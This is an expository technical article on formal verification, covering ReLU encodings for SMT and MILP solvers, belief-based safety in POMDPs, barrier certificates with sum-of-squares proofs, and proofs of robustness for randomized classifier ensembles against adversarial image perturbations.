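# Proving robustness of classifier ensembles, and safety of decisions under partial observability with barrier certificates

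## What is being proved, and with which tools

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property in every situation the property covers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces it to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved a small factorial program correct. He dates the first translation of a neural network into constraints for a verifier to 2010, in work by Pulina and Tacchella. One line of research since then studies ensembles of classifiers whose input someone may have slightly altered. A classifier is a program that sorts an input into one of a fixed set of classes, and an ensemble uses several classifiers together. Another line studies policies, which are rules for choosing actions, in systems that observe their surroundings only through noisy sensors. Both lines use a small set of tools, each of which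 can be explained with an example in one or two variables.

### Classifiers and local robustness

A neural-network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, computes a score for every class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Proving a program correct requires a precise definition of the right answer, which people can write for a factorial program but not for "picture of a cat". Researchers therefore verify properties of classifiers that are weaker than correctness. The most studied is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the output.

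Local robustness concerns one input, $x_0$, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the proof must cover. The classifier is locally robust at $x_0$ if it gives every input within ε of $x_0$ the same class as $x_0$.

The meaning of "within ε" depends on the norm used to measure distance. In the maximum norm, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 at once. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) uses the Manhattan norm, which limits the total change across all pixels to ε. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, the maximum norm allows 784 times as much total change as the Manhattan norm at the same ε, so two robustness results with the same ε can be very different claims. The paper also compares the output with the true label, whereas the definition above compares it with the classifier's own answer at $x_0$. An image that the classifier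 already gets wrong therefore counts as a failure in the paper even without any perturbation.

A classifier small enough to check by hand takes a single brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, where ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. It answers "light" if $v$ exceeds 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, so the answer changes at $x = 0.75$. At $x_0 = 0.55$ the classifier is locally robust for ε = 0.1, because every input from 0.45 to 0.65 is classified as dark. It is not locally robust for ε = 0.25, because the range then includes 0.8, which is classified as light.

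The usual way to examine a classifier is to attack it, that is, to search for a nearby input that changes the answer. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust there, but a failed one may mean either that no such input exists or that the search missed it. With ε = 0.25, the brightnesses that change the answer, from 0.75 to 0.8, make up a tenth of the range, and a tester who draws twenty brightnesses at random misses them about 12 per cent of the time. Real attacks search far more cleverly, but they search hundreds of dimensions instead of one and can still miss a bad input.

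Two words describe what a verifier promises. It is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. (A program that answers "don't know" to everything is sound, so soundness on its own is cheap.)

Incompleteness usually comes from approximation. Some networks use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of the ReLU, and linear arithmetic cannot describe it exactly. Albarghouthi encloses the curve in boxes. For inputs between 0 and 1, his formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, but a verifier using this box cannot prove that the output is below 0.7. Because the box also allows 0.73, the verifier returns a counterexample that the real function never produces. Anything it does prove with the boxes still holds, because they contain the whole curve.

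### Solvers, and how a ReLU becomes linear constraints

Exact verifiers usually use a general-purpose solver to search for a counterexample. The user writes constraints requiring that the input lies within ε of $x_0$, that the network computes its output from that input, and that the output belongs to a wrong class. Any input that satisfies these constraints is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the classifier is locally robust. With ten classes, this takes nine problems, one for each wrong class, as *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) describes.

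An SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories) accepts formulas that join inequalities with *and*, *or* and *not*. It first treats each inequality as a variable that is either true or false, finds values that satisfy the formula's logical structure, and then calls an arithmetic routine to check whether the inequalities can hold together. For example, "$x \le 0$ and $x \ge 10$" has the structure "$p$ and $q$", which is satisfied only when both are true. The arithmetic routine rejects that combination, so the formula has no solution. An MILP solver (mixed-integer linear programming) takes a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, with no *or*, and restricts some variables to whole numbers. It then maximizes or minimizes a linear expression. Typically it first lets the whole-number variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy, and then splits the problem into cases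 until the fractions are gone. Albarghouthi treats the two problems as equivalent for formulas in linear arithmetic, but prefers SMT because the same formula can also involve text strings or machine integers.

The awkward part of a network is the ReLU, because it is an either-or: the output is zero if the input is negative, and equals the input otherwise. An SMT formula can state this directly. An MILP has to imitate the *or* with a variable $s$ that is 0 or 1. Call the ReLU's input $u$ and its output $v$, and suppose that $u$ lies between known bounds $L < 0 < U$. Four inequalities then do the job:

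$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge u, \qquad v \le U s, \qquad v \le u - L(1-s).$$

If $s = 0$, the bound $v \le Us$ forces $v$ to be zero, so $v \ge u$ allows only $u \le 0$. If $s = 1$, the last inequality becomes $v \le u$, which with $v \ge u$ gives $v = u$. The encoding is therefore exact. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) notes that $s$ is ambiguous only at $u = 0$, where it can take either value.

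In the brightness example with ε = 0.1, $x$ runs from 0.45 to 0.65, so $u = 2x - 1$ runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The constraint $v \le 0.3s$ keeps $v$ at or below 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 that "light" requires, and this completes the proof. With ε = 0.25, the bounds on $u$ become −0.4 and 0.6, and a solver that maximizes $v$ returns $s = 1$, $v = 0.6$ and $x = 0.8$, the same bad input as before.

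If $s$ could be any fraction between 0 and 1, the four inequalities would allow outputs that the ReLU cannot produce. For example, with ε still at 0.25, the true output at $u = 0$ is 0, but $s = 0.4$ allows $v$ to be as high as 0.24. The relaxed problem is still sound, since it admits all the real behaviour, but it loses completeness in the same way as the boxes around the sigmoid. Solvers therefore keep $s$ a whole number, although this can double the number of cases for every ReLU whose input can take either sign. Where the bounds show that the input never changes sign, the ReLU is a linear function and needs no $s$. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes MIPVerify, the verifier that Tjeng and colleagues built on this encoding, as both sound and complete.

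These encodings idealize the network by using real-valued variables, while a running network computes with finite precision. Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard in which networks proved robust over the reals turn out not to be robust in finite-precision arithmetic. Some verifiers account for rounding, but most research uses real arithmetic because solving the exact machine version takes more computation in practice.

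### Acting on what the sensors show

A classifier answers once. A machine that acts has to go on choosing, each choice affects what happens next, and often it cannot tell for certain what state it is in. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, build it from these parts, shown here for a factory machine that may have developed a fault:

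- a finite set of states: the machine is *sound* or *faulty*, with a starting probability for each;
- a finite set of actions: *run* it or *repair* it;
- transition probabilities $T(q,a,q')$, the chance that action $a$ takes state $q$ to state $q'$: a run turns a sound machine faulty with probability 0.1, and a faulty one stays faulty until somebody repairs it;
- a set of observations: the sensor gives an *alarm* or stays *silent*;
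- observation probabilities $O(q,a,z)$, the chance of observation $z$ when action $a$ has led to state $q$: after a run the alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound.

The operator never sees the state. What the operator can keep is a belief $b$, the probability of each state given all actions and observations so far. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

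$$b_t(q') = \frac{O(q',a,z)\sum_{q} T(q,a,q')\,b_{t-1}(q)}{\sum_{q''} O(q'',a,z)\sum_{q} T(q,a,q'')\,b_{t-1}(q)}.$$

The inner sum predicts the system's state after the action, the factor $O$ weights that prediction by how well it fits the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Say the belief in a fault is 0.2 and the operator runs the machine. Before the operator looks at the sensor, the chance of a fault is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the chance that the machine is sound is 0.72. Then the alarm goes off. The weights are 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224 for faulty and 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144 for sound, so the new belief in a fault is 0.224 / (0.224 + 0.144), or about 0.61. If the sensor had stayed silent, the belief would have dropped to about 0.09.

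A policy maps beliefs to actions, for example "repair once the belief in a fault exceeds one half". Ahmadi and colleagues call the system safe if the total belief in the unsafe states never exceeds a constant λ. With λ = 0.7, the machine still meets this condition after one alarm. If the operator ignores the alarm and runs the machine again, a second alarm raises the belief to about 0.88, which is above λ.

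If such a bound holds along every sequence of observations, it also limits the unconditional probability of being in an unsafe state at any given moment, because that probability is an average of the beliefs over all the sequences. The probability of having been unsafe at some moment can be larger than λ. All of this assumes that the probabilities in the model are right.

Although the real state of a POMDP is hidden, the next belief can be calculated from the current belief, the action and the observation. A POMDP is therefore a dynamical system whose state is a list of probabilities, so methods from control theory can be applied to it.

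### Barrier certificates

Take first a system with nothing hidden, which moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$ at each step. It starts somewhere in a set $X_0$, and the aim is to prove that it never enters an unsafe set $X_u$. One could compute all the states it can reach and check that none is unsafe, but for most systems that set is hard to compute, and the system may run for ever. A barrier certificate avoids the computation. In the form that Lewis, Soudjani and Zuliani (2024), in *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Discrete-Time Barrier Certificates*, give, it is a function $B$ from states to numbers such that

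$$B(x) \le 0 \text{ on } X_0, \qquad B(x) > 0 \text{ on } X_u, \qquad B(f(x)) \le B(x) \text{ for every state } x.$$

To see that this suffices, suppose a trajectory starts in $X_0$ and reaches an unsafe state $x_T$. No step increases $B$, so $B(x_T) \le B(x_{T-1}) \le \dots \le B(x_0) \le 0$. But $x_T$ is unsafe, so $B(x_T) > 0$, a contradiction. The argument works for any trajectory length $T$, so the result covers all future time.

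For an example, let $x$ be a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane and $y$ its sideways drift, in suitable units, and let the steering replace $(x, y)$ by $\left(\tfrac{x+y}{2}, \tfrac{y}{2}\right)$ at each step. The vehicle starts with $x^2 + y^2 \le 1$, and the lane ends at distance 2 on either side. Try $B = x^2 + y^2 - 1$. At the start it is zero or less. Outside the lane $x^2$ is at least 4, so $B$ is at least 3. What is left is to show that no step increases $B$, and some algebra turns this into the claim that

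$$B(x,y) - B\!\left(\tfrac{x+y}{2},\tfrac{y}{2}\right) = \tfrac14\left(3x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2\right)$$

is never negative. The middle term can be negative, so this needs an argument.

Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas developed the method in the early 2000s for continuous-time systems, where the derivative of $B$ along the motion replaces the difference between steps. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, compares it to the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that control theorists use to prove that a system settles down without having to solve its equations. In one of his examples, the starting set contains an unstable resting point, and the system can stay near it for arbitrarily long. Computing the reachable states up to some finite time therefore cannot prove safety, but a polynomial of degree four can. He also reports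 a successful application to a NASA life-support system with six operating modes and ten continuous variables.

Every safe system like the one above has a certificate, because $B$ can be set to 0 on every state the system can reach and 1 everywhere else. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) accordingly treats the existence of a certificate as necessary and sufficient for safety. But writing down this $B$ requires computing the set of reachable states, which the certificate was meant to avoid. On a finite graph, the search for a certificate can be exhaustive. Prajna takes thirteen states joined by arrows and uses a linear program to look for an assignment of numbers to states that never rises along an arrow and still separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. No such assignment exists, and the companion program shows why by finding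 a path from starting state 2 through 5, 6 and 10 to unsafe state 13. If the arrow between 2 and 5 is reversed, a certificate exists.

With continuous states, one has to choose a family of functions to search, usually polynomials up to some degree. The method is then no longer complete, since a failed search may only mean that the degree was too low. In Prajna's version for systems with random noise, the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set. For one such system, raising the polynomial degree from four to ten lowered the bound from 0.824 to 0.157.

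The step condition is also stricter than safety requires. Ensuring that a state with $B \le 0$ never leads to one with $B > 0$ would be enough. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses this weaker condition, with the signs reversed so that $B$ is positive where the system is safe. The stricter condition is useful because any weighted average of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it, so optimization software can search the set of such functions directly.

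### Sums of squares

What the lane example still needs is a proof that $3x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2$ is never negative. Rewrite it:

$$3x^2 - 2xy + 2y^2 = (x-y)^2 + 2x^2 + y^2.$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the vehicle stays in its lane.

A computer finds such rewritings by way of matrices. The polynomial equals $(x, y)\,Q\,(x, y)^{\mathsf T}$ with

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

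and a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some matrix $Q$ of this kind, built on a suitable list of products of the variables, is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. Semidefinite programming is a well-developed technique for finding such matrices, and it works just as well when the coefficients of $B$ are themselves unknown. A sum-of-squares program can therefore look for the certificate and its proof at once.

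Conditions that need to hold only on part of the space take one more step. For example, $B$ must be positive outside the lane, where $x^2 - 4 \ge 0$. Subtracting $x^2 - 4$ from $B$ leaves $y^2 + 3$, which is again a sum of squares, so $B$ is at least 3 outside the lane. In general, the program multiplies the expression that describes the region by another unknown sum of squares before subtracting it from $B$.

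Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. The standard example is Motzkin's, $x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2 + 1$. The method is sound, but it can therefore miss a valid certificate even at the right degree. Prajna uses sums of squares anyway because testing for non-negativity is intractable in general.

Checking a proposed certificate is much easier than finding one, and the proposal can come from any source. In *LLM2Cert* and *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), a language model suggests the function $B$, which may well be wrong. An SMT solver, the proof assistant Lean or a sum-of-squares program then checks whether it is valid. SMT solvers can also find a certificate's coefficients, as *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) mentions, so the same software can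 check both classifiers and controllers.

Besides sharing software, the proofs for classifiers and POMDPs both cover many cases without checking each one. Prajna's original conditions allow for a disturbance, an outside input that can take any value in a given set at any time, and require that $B$ not increase whatever the disturbance does. If a belief replaces the state and the sensor reading replaces the disturbance, the result is a claim about every sequence of observations. A sensor with two readings can produce over a trillion such sequences in forty steps, and the certificate covers them all with one inequality about a single step. Similarly, the bound $v \le 0.3$ covered the infinitely many perturbed brightnesses between 0.45 and 0.65 without testing any of them.

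## Neural-network ensembles facing an attacker who randomizes

A perturbation that fools one classifier may not fool another. The owner of several classifiers can therefore pick one at random for each input, so that an attacker doesn't know which one will be used. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, model this as a game in which a learner chooses a classifier from a finite set and an attacker chooses a perturbation of size at most ε, without seeing each other's choices. If the classifier gets the perturbed image wrong, the attacker gains a point and the learner loses one, so the game is zero-sum. A year later, Gross and colleagues turned the game into a verification problem, where the goal is to prove that no attacker can reach a given score, however they randomize.

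Randomizing helps the attacker when no single perturbation fools every classifier. Gross and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that each divide the plane with a straight line. Suppose, in such a case, that the data point is at the origin, classifier 1 errs wherever the first coordinate exceeds 1, classifier 2 errs wherever it is below −1, and ε = 1.5. A push to the right fools only classifier 1 and a push to the left fools only classifier 2, so any single push leaves one classifier correct. If the attacker tosses a coin between the two pushes, each classifier is wrong half the time. The attacker cannot force a higher error rate, because a learner who tosses a coin between the classifiers is wrong at most half the time against any push.

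To find good mixes in larger cases, Perdomo and Singer use an algorithm called multiplicative weights. Every classifier starts with the same weight. In each round, the attacker computes the perturbation that does the most damage against the current weights. Every classifier it fools loses weight, so the next perturbation focuses more on the classifiers it did not fool. After enough rounds, drawing one of the collected perturbations at random is close to the best the attacker can do. With five classifiers, their proof requires 644 rounds to come within 0.1 of the optimum, though they ran 30 in the experiments.

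They tested this on five linear classifiers for the handwritten digits 0 to 2. For each image, they measured how often the most resistant classifier was right, then averaged the results over 100 images. The best single perturbation per image reduced this average to 30 per cent, and the best mix of perturbations reduced it to 16.8 per cent. Against five standard networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average was 36 per cent with one perturbation per image and 24.2 per cent with a mix. The usual shortcut of attacking the average of the five networks left it at 55 per cent.

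Perdomo and Singer could compute the most damaging perturbation exactly for the linear classifiers, but they approximated it by gradient descent for the networks, so 24.2 per cent is not a proven limit.

### The misclassification value

Gross and colleagues start from a finite set $X$ of labelled images and a finite set $C$ of classifiers. A deterministic attack, or plan, δ assigns to every image in $X$ one perturbation of at most ε in the Manhattan norm. Write $M_c(\delta)$ for the number of images that classifier $c$ gets wrong under that plan. (If the two highest scores tie, the classifier's answer is undefined, and this counts as an error.) A randomized attack is a set of plans $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$. Its misclassification value is

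$$\mathrm{Val} = \min_{c \in C}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\, M_c(\delta_i),$$

the expected share of errors made by whichever classifier holds up best. The ensemble is (ε, α)-robust if every randomized attack within ε has a value below α. The two classifiers in the example above are robust for α = 0.6 but not for α = 0.5.

Perdomo and Singer solve a separate game for each image and average the results, whereas Gross and colleagues average over the images first and then take the minimum over classifiers. Suppose there are two images, and the attacker can make only classifier 1 fail on the first and only classifier 2 fail on the second. Each image has a classifier that always gets it right, so Perdomo and Singer's average is 0. But a plan that perturbs both images makes each classifier wrong on one of the two, so Gross and colleagues' misclassification value is 0.5. The larger value is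 the relevant one if the owner must choose a classifier, or the odds of using each one, before seeing the image, and in that case averaging the per-image results can make an ensemble look safer than it is.

### One random choice against every attack

Read literally, (ε, α)-robustness guarantees that for each attack some classifier in the ensemble does well, but not that a majority vote does. For example, suppose an attacker can fool any two of three classifiers together on one image, but never all three. The attacker can then defeat a majority vote every time. The ensemble is still (ε, 0.7)-robust, because each classifier is fooled by only two of the three possible perturbations, which makes the misclassification value 2/3.

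A promise that some classifier does well seems of little use to an owner who does not know the attack and therefore cannot tell which classifier it is. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games removes this difficulty. It applies here because a plan matters only through its error counts, of which there are finitely many combinations. If $r_c$ is the probability with which the owner picks classifier $c$, the theorem gives

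$$\max_{(\delta_i,\,p_i)}\ \min_{c \in C}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} p_i\, M_c(\delta_i) \;=\; \min_{r}\ \max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C} r_c\, M_c(\delta).$$

The left side is the highest value any randomized attack can reach. On the right, the owner fixes the odds $r$ first, and the attacker then responds with the most damaging attack. So if the ensemble is (ε, α)-robust, one fixed set of odds keeps the expected share of errors below α against every attack. The proof is therefore about an ensemble that answers by drawing a member at random.

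The attacker must not learn which classifier was drawn. An attacker who knows that classifier 1 will be used can target it, and in the two-classifier example that attack always succeeds. If the owner draws once and uses the same classifier for a year, an attacker has plenty of time to find out which one it is.

The equality does not depend on the data set being small. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that if both players may randomize, the general game between attacker and classifier has no duality gap, meaning the two sides of the equation are equal.

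### What the best odds look like

Researchers who study the defender's side of the game call the right-hand quantity adversarial risk. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) define it as the expected error of a randomly drawn classifier under the worst perturbation, and they look for the odds of drawing each classifier that minimize it. On a finite data set, that minimum equals the highest misclassification value in Gross and colleagues' sense, so Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorems apply to both.

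For two classifiers, let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each classifier alone, and let $D$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either one but never both with the same perturbation. If $D > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$, the owner minimizes the risk by using each classifier half the time, which gives a risk of $(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - D)/2$. Otherwise the owner should use the better classifier alone. For instance, if each classifier fails on half the images and $D$ is 0.3, tossing a coin lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.35. For any number of classifiers, sorted by increasing $\eta_k$, Dbouk and Shanbhag show that the risk is at least the smallest of the ratios $\eta_k/k$ and at most the largest $\eta_k$. So three classifiers that each fail on 60 per cent of the images can reach a risk of 20 per cent at best, and no choice of odds raises it above 60 per cent.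 By contrast, an ensemble that averages its members' scores can do worse than its worst member.

These results also help explain why an earlier defence failed. Pinot and colleagues argued in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one, and proposed a defence that used one network 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Dbouk and Shanbhag broke it with a stronger attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022). They trace the inflated scores of such defences to search algorithms that can miss a damaging perturbation even when every member classifies the image correctly. Their 2023 theorem also implies that a 90/10 split can never be the unique best choice for two classifiers. In Pinot and colleagues' defence, an attacker could fool the second network on every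 image, so $D$ could not exceed $|\eta_1 - \eta_2|$ and mixing could not help.

Guided by the theory, Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained ensembles. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, an ensemble that picked one of its four networks at random for each prediction kept 52.1 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 48.7 per cent for a single network trained the standard way. Each prediction still required only one network's computation. These accuracies were measured by running attacks and are not proven guarantees.

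### How many plans are enough

The number of plans $m$ that the attacker may mix must be set before the solver runs, because every plan adds variables. Gross and colleagues show that $(|X|+1)^{|C|}$ plans always suffice, which is 125 plans for three classifiers and four images. A plan affects the value only through its list of error counts, one for each classifier. Each count is a whole number from 0 to $|X|$, so there are $(|X|+1)^{|C|}$ possible lists. If two plans in an attack have the same list, the attacker can drop one and give its probability to the other without changing the value.

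A geometric argument that the paper does not use lowers the published bound on the number of plans to $|C|$. With three classifiers, each plan's list of error counts is a point in three-dimensional space, and mixing plans produces exactly the points of the solid spanned by those points. The best mix lies on the surface of this solid, because from any interior point the attacker could raise all three error counts together. The surface consists of flat polygons, and every point on a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners, so three plans suffice, whereas the published bound is 125. If the points all lie in one plane, the same triangle argument applies to the whole figure. In general, by Carathéodory's theorem, a point of a $d$-dimensional convex figure is a mix of at most $d+1$ corners. Since a face has dimension at most $|C|-1$, at most $|C|$ plans are necessary.

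Fewer plans are not always enough. Suppose that the attacker can produce the error counts (4, 4, 3), (4, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 4) for three classifiers on four images, and nothing better. If the attacker uses each plan a third of the time, every classifier is wrong on 11/3 images on average, which gives a value of 0.917. With only two of the plans, the attacker does best by choosing between them with equal probability. One classifier then fails on all four images and the other two fail on 3.5 on average, so the value is 0.875. The attacker therefore needs all three plans to reach α = 0.9.

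### Why the problem is hard

Gross and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attack of a given value exists is NP-hard, so an algorithm that was fast in every case would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems that have none known. They start from a problem about a single ReLU network that Katz and colleagues showed to be NP-hard in 2017. Given an interval for each input and each output, the problem is to decide whether some inputs within their intervals produce outputs within theirs.

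The reduction turns every interval bound into a classifier that an attacker fools exactly when the bound holds. The data set contains a single point, the origin, with true class 1, and ties count as errors. For a lower bound $g \ge \ell$ on a quantity $g$ computed by the network, the classifier gives class 1 the constant score $\ell$ and class 2 the score $g$, so a perturbation fools it exactly when $g \ge \ell$. For an upper bound $g \le u$, class 1 has score 1 and class 2 has score $\max(0,\, 1 - \max(0,\, g - u))$, which equals 1 when $g \le u$ and is smaller otherwise, so a perturbation fools the classifier exactly when $g \le u$. A perturbation that fools all these classifiers is therefore an input that meets all the bounds. It is also an attack of value 1, and an attack can reach value 1 only if each of its plans fools every classifier on every image.

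Katz and colleagues' proof had gaps. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs them and shows that the problem stays hard for networks with just one layer, so the reduction is still valid. All of the reduction's hard instances have one data point and α = 1, so its proof of hardness depends on the networks and their number, not on randomization or the size of the data set.

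Perdomo and Singer give a hardness result for ensembles of much simpler members, binary linear classifiers, when the number of classifiers grows with the input dimension. Their proof encodes the subset-sum problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target $B$. Each number becomes the weight of one classifier, and the attacker can fool any subset of the classifiers, so causing a total loss of exactly $B$ is as hard as subset sum. But an attacker wants the largest loss, and in these instances the attacker gets that simply by fooling all the classifiers at once. The proof as written therefore does not show that finding the most damaging perturbation is hard. The claim is probably right, since finding a point that lies in as many of a given set of half-spaces as possible is a classic hard problem.

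### Writing the attack as constraints

To look for an attack with $m$ plans, Gross and colleagues give the solver a variable for every pixel change in every plan and a probability $p_i$ for each plan. For image $j$, classifier $c$ and plan $i$, a variable $\ell^c_{i,j}$ is 1 if the classifier gets the perturbed image wrong and 0 otherwise. The constraints are

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i} p_i\,\ell^c_{i,j} \ge \alpha |X| \ \text{ for every } c \in C, \qquad \sum_{k}\bigl|\delta_i^{j,k}\bigr| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i, j, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1, \quad p_i \ge 0,$$

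where $\delta_i^{j,k}$ is the change that plan $i$ makes to pixel $k$ of image $j$. To these they add the equations that compute each network's output. A solution is an attack of value at least α. If the solver proves that no solution exists, no mix of $m$ plans reaches α.

An SMT solver accepts the definition of $\ell^c_{i,j}$ directly as an if-then-else expression. An MILP solver needs more help, because $p_i\,\ell^c_{i,j}$ multiplies two unknowns and a linear program allows no such products. The way out is that one of the two is always 0 or 1. Write $p$ and $\ell$ for the two factors and introduce a new variable $w$ between 0 and 1 to stand for their product, with

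$$w \ge p - 2(1-\ell), \qquad w \le p + 2(1-\ell), \qquad w \le 2\ell.$$

If $\ell = 1$, the first two inequalities force $w = p$. If $\ell = 0$, they hold automatically and the third forces $w = 0$. This is a big-M trick, named after the constant $M$, here 2, which is large enough to make an inequality hold automatically. The ReLU constraints use the same trick, with the bounds on the ReLU's input in place of $M$.

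Each combination of classifier, image and plan needs its own copy of a network, because each perturbed image produces different internal values. With $m$ plans, the problem contains $|C| \cdot |X| \cdot m$ copies. For three classifiers and four images, using the published bound on $m$ would require 1,500 copies in a single problem, while using three plans requires 36.

### What the experiments proved

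Gross and colleagues ran 29 benchmarks with the SMT solver Z3 and the MILP solver Gurobi, allowing 7,200 seconds for each. The ensembles had two or three binary classifiers, all neural networks of up to about six layers, and the data sets had two or four images. Most images were handwritten digits scaled down to between 6×6 and 10×10 pixels, and the rest showed two kinds of German traffic sign at 10×10.

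Z3 finished four benchmarks, all of them cases in which an attack exists, and never completed a proof of robustness. Gurobi found an attack in nineteen benchmarks and reported robustness in eight. It ran out of time on two, both with traffic signs. These are the ten benchmarks in which it found no attack:

| Benchmark | Images | Networks | Data points | Plans $m$ | α | ε | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
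| 20 | digits 3 and 6, 8×8 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.005 | robust, 7 s |
| 21 | digits 7 and 8, 6×6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | robust, 4 s |
| 22 | digits 7 and 8, 6×6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | robust, 4 s |
| 23 | digits 7 and 8, 6×6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | robust, 71 s |
| 24 | digits 0 and 2, 9×9 | 3 | 4 | 27 | 1 | 0.01 | robust, 108 s |
| 25 | digits 0 and 2, 9×9 | 3 | 4 | 30 | 1 | 0.01 | robust, 120 s |
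| 26 | traffic signs, 10×10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 | robust, 17 s |
| 27 | traffic signs, 10×10 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | timeout |
| 28 | traffic signs, 10×10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | robust, 45 s |
| 29 | traffic signs, 10×10 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.01 | timeout |

Benchmarks 26 and 27 differ only in the listed ε, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the running time from 17 seconds to more than two hours. Benchmarks 28 and 29 have identical entries in every column, yet Gurobi finished one in 45 seconds and never finished the other. Something missing from the table must greatly affect running time. It is probably the networks' architecture, since Gross and colleagues report that running times depend mainly on the number and type of layers.

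Six of the eight proofs establish only a very weak claim, robustness at α = 1. An attacker reaches value 1 only by fooling every network on every image, so robustness at this threshold means that at least one image has no perturbation that fools all the networks together. One network that classifies one image correctly under every perturbation is enough to guarantee this. The number of plans doesn't matter at α = 1, because an attack of value 1 can always be a single plan. Benchmarks 24 and 25 used 27 and 30 plans, although one would have been enough. Both took exactly four seconds per plan, so the extra time seems to have come more from building a longer list of constraints than from a harder search.

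Benchmark 22 is more doubtful. It has three networks, four images and a threshold of 0.9, and the solver considered attacks with only two plans. With the error counts (4, 4, 3), (4, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 4), two plans reach 0.875 and three reach 0.917, so the run alone does not establish that the ensemble is (0.1, 0.9)-robust. Benchmark 23 probably supplies the missing evidence. It has the same pair of digits, image size and threshold, but a larger budget of 0.3 and seven plans, more than the three required. If its networks and images are the same as those of benchmark 22, robustness at 0.3 implies robustness at 0.1, but the table does not show whether they are.

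The choice of budgets limits what the benchmarks can show about randomized attacks. All eight proofs have ε of 0.3 or less, all nineteen successful attacks have ε of 50 or more, and Gross and colleagues ran nothing in between. A budget of 50 or more is also very large for images this small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no change to a 6×6 image can exceed 36 in total, so the budget of 60 in benchmark 14 would let the attacker replace the image with any other. The listed constraints also do not keep the altered pixels within a valid range.

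When Gross and colleagues used Gurobi to find the most damaging attack instead of any attack above α, the attack reached a value of 1 in all nineteen cases. They compared it with two simpler attackers that first compute the best plan against each of the three networks separately. Choosing among those plans at random gave 0.33 every time, and using the best of them gave between 0.25 and 0.75. These results are good evidence for optimizing against all the networks jointly, but not for randomizing, because a single plan that fools every network already reaches a value of 1. In their work on linear classifiers, Perdomo and Singer avoided this problem by choosing budgets between the smallest and largest distances from an image to a decision boundary, and randomizing clearly helped at those budgets.

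### Solving one image at a time

The encoding puts all the images and plans into one large problem, although the errors on different images add up. Once the owner's odds $r$ are fixed, the attacker can pick the worst perturbation for each image separately. A perturbation's effect depends only on which classifiers it fools, and Dbouk and Shanbhag use this to rewrite the risk. With $|C|$ classifiers, there are at most $2^{|C|}$ possible sets of fooled classifiers for each image, regardless of the networks' internal structure. Perdomo and Singer had earlier made a similar observation about regions of the input space.

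For verification this suggests a different procedure, which Gross and colleagues did not try. For each image $x$ and each non-empty set $S$ of classifiers, ask a solver whether some perturbation within ε fools every member of $S$. That takes at most $|X|(2^{|C|}-1)$ queries, or 28 for three classifiers and four images. Each is an ordinary robustness query about one image, with the networks in $S$ placed side by side so that they share an input. A small linear program then combines the answers:

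$$\min_{r,\,t}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} t_x \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_x \ge \sum_{c \in S} r_c \ \text{ whenever a perturbation of } x \text{ fools all of } S, \qquad \sum_c r_c = 1, \quad r_c,\, t_x \ge 0.$$

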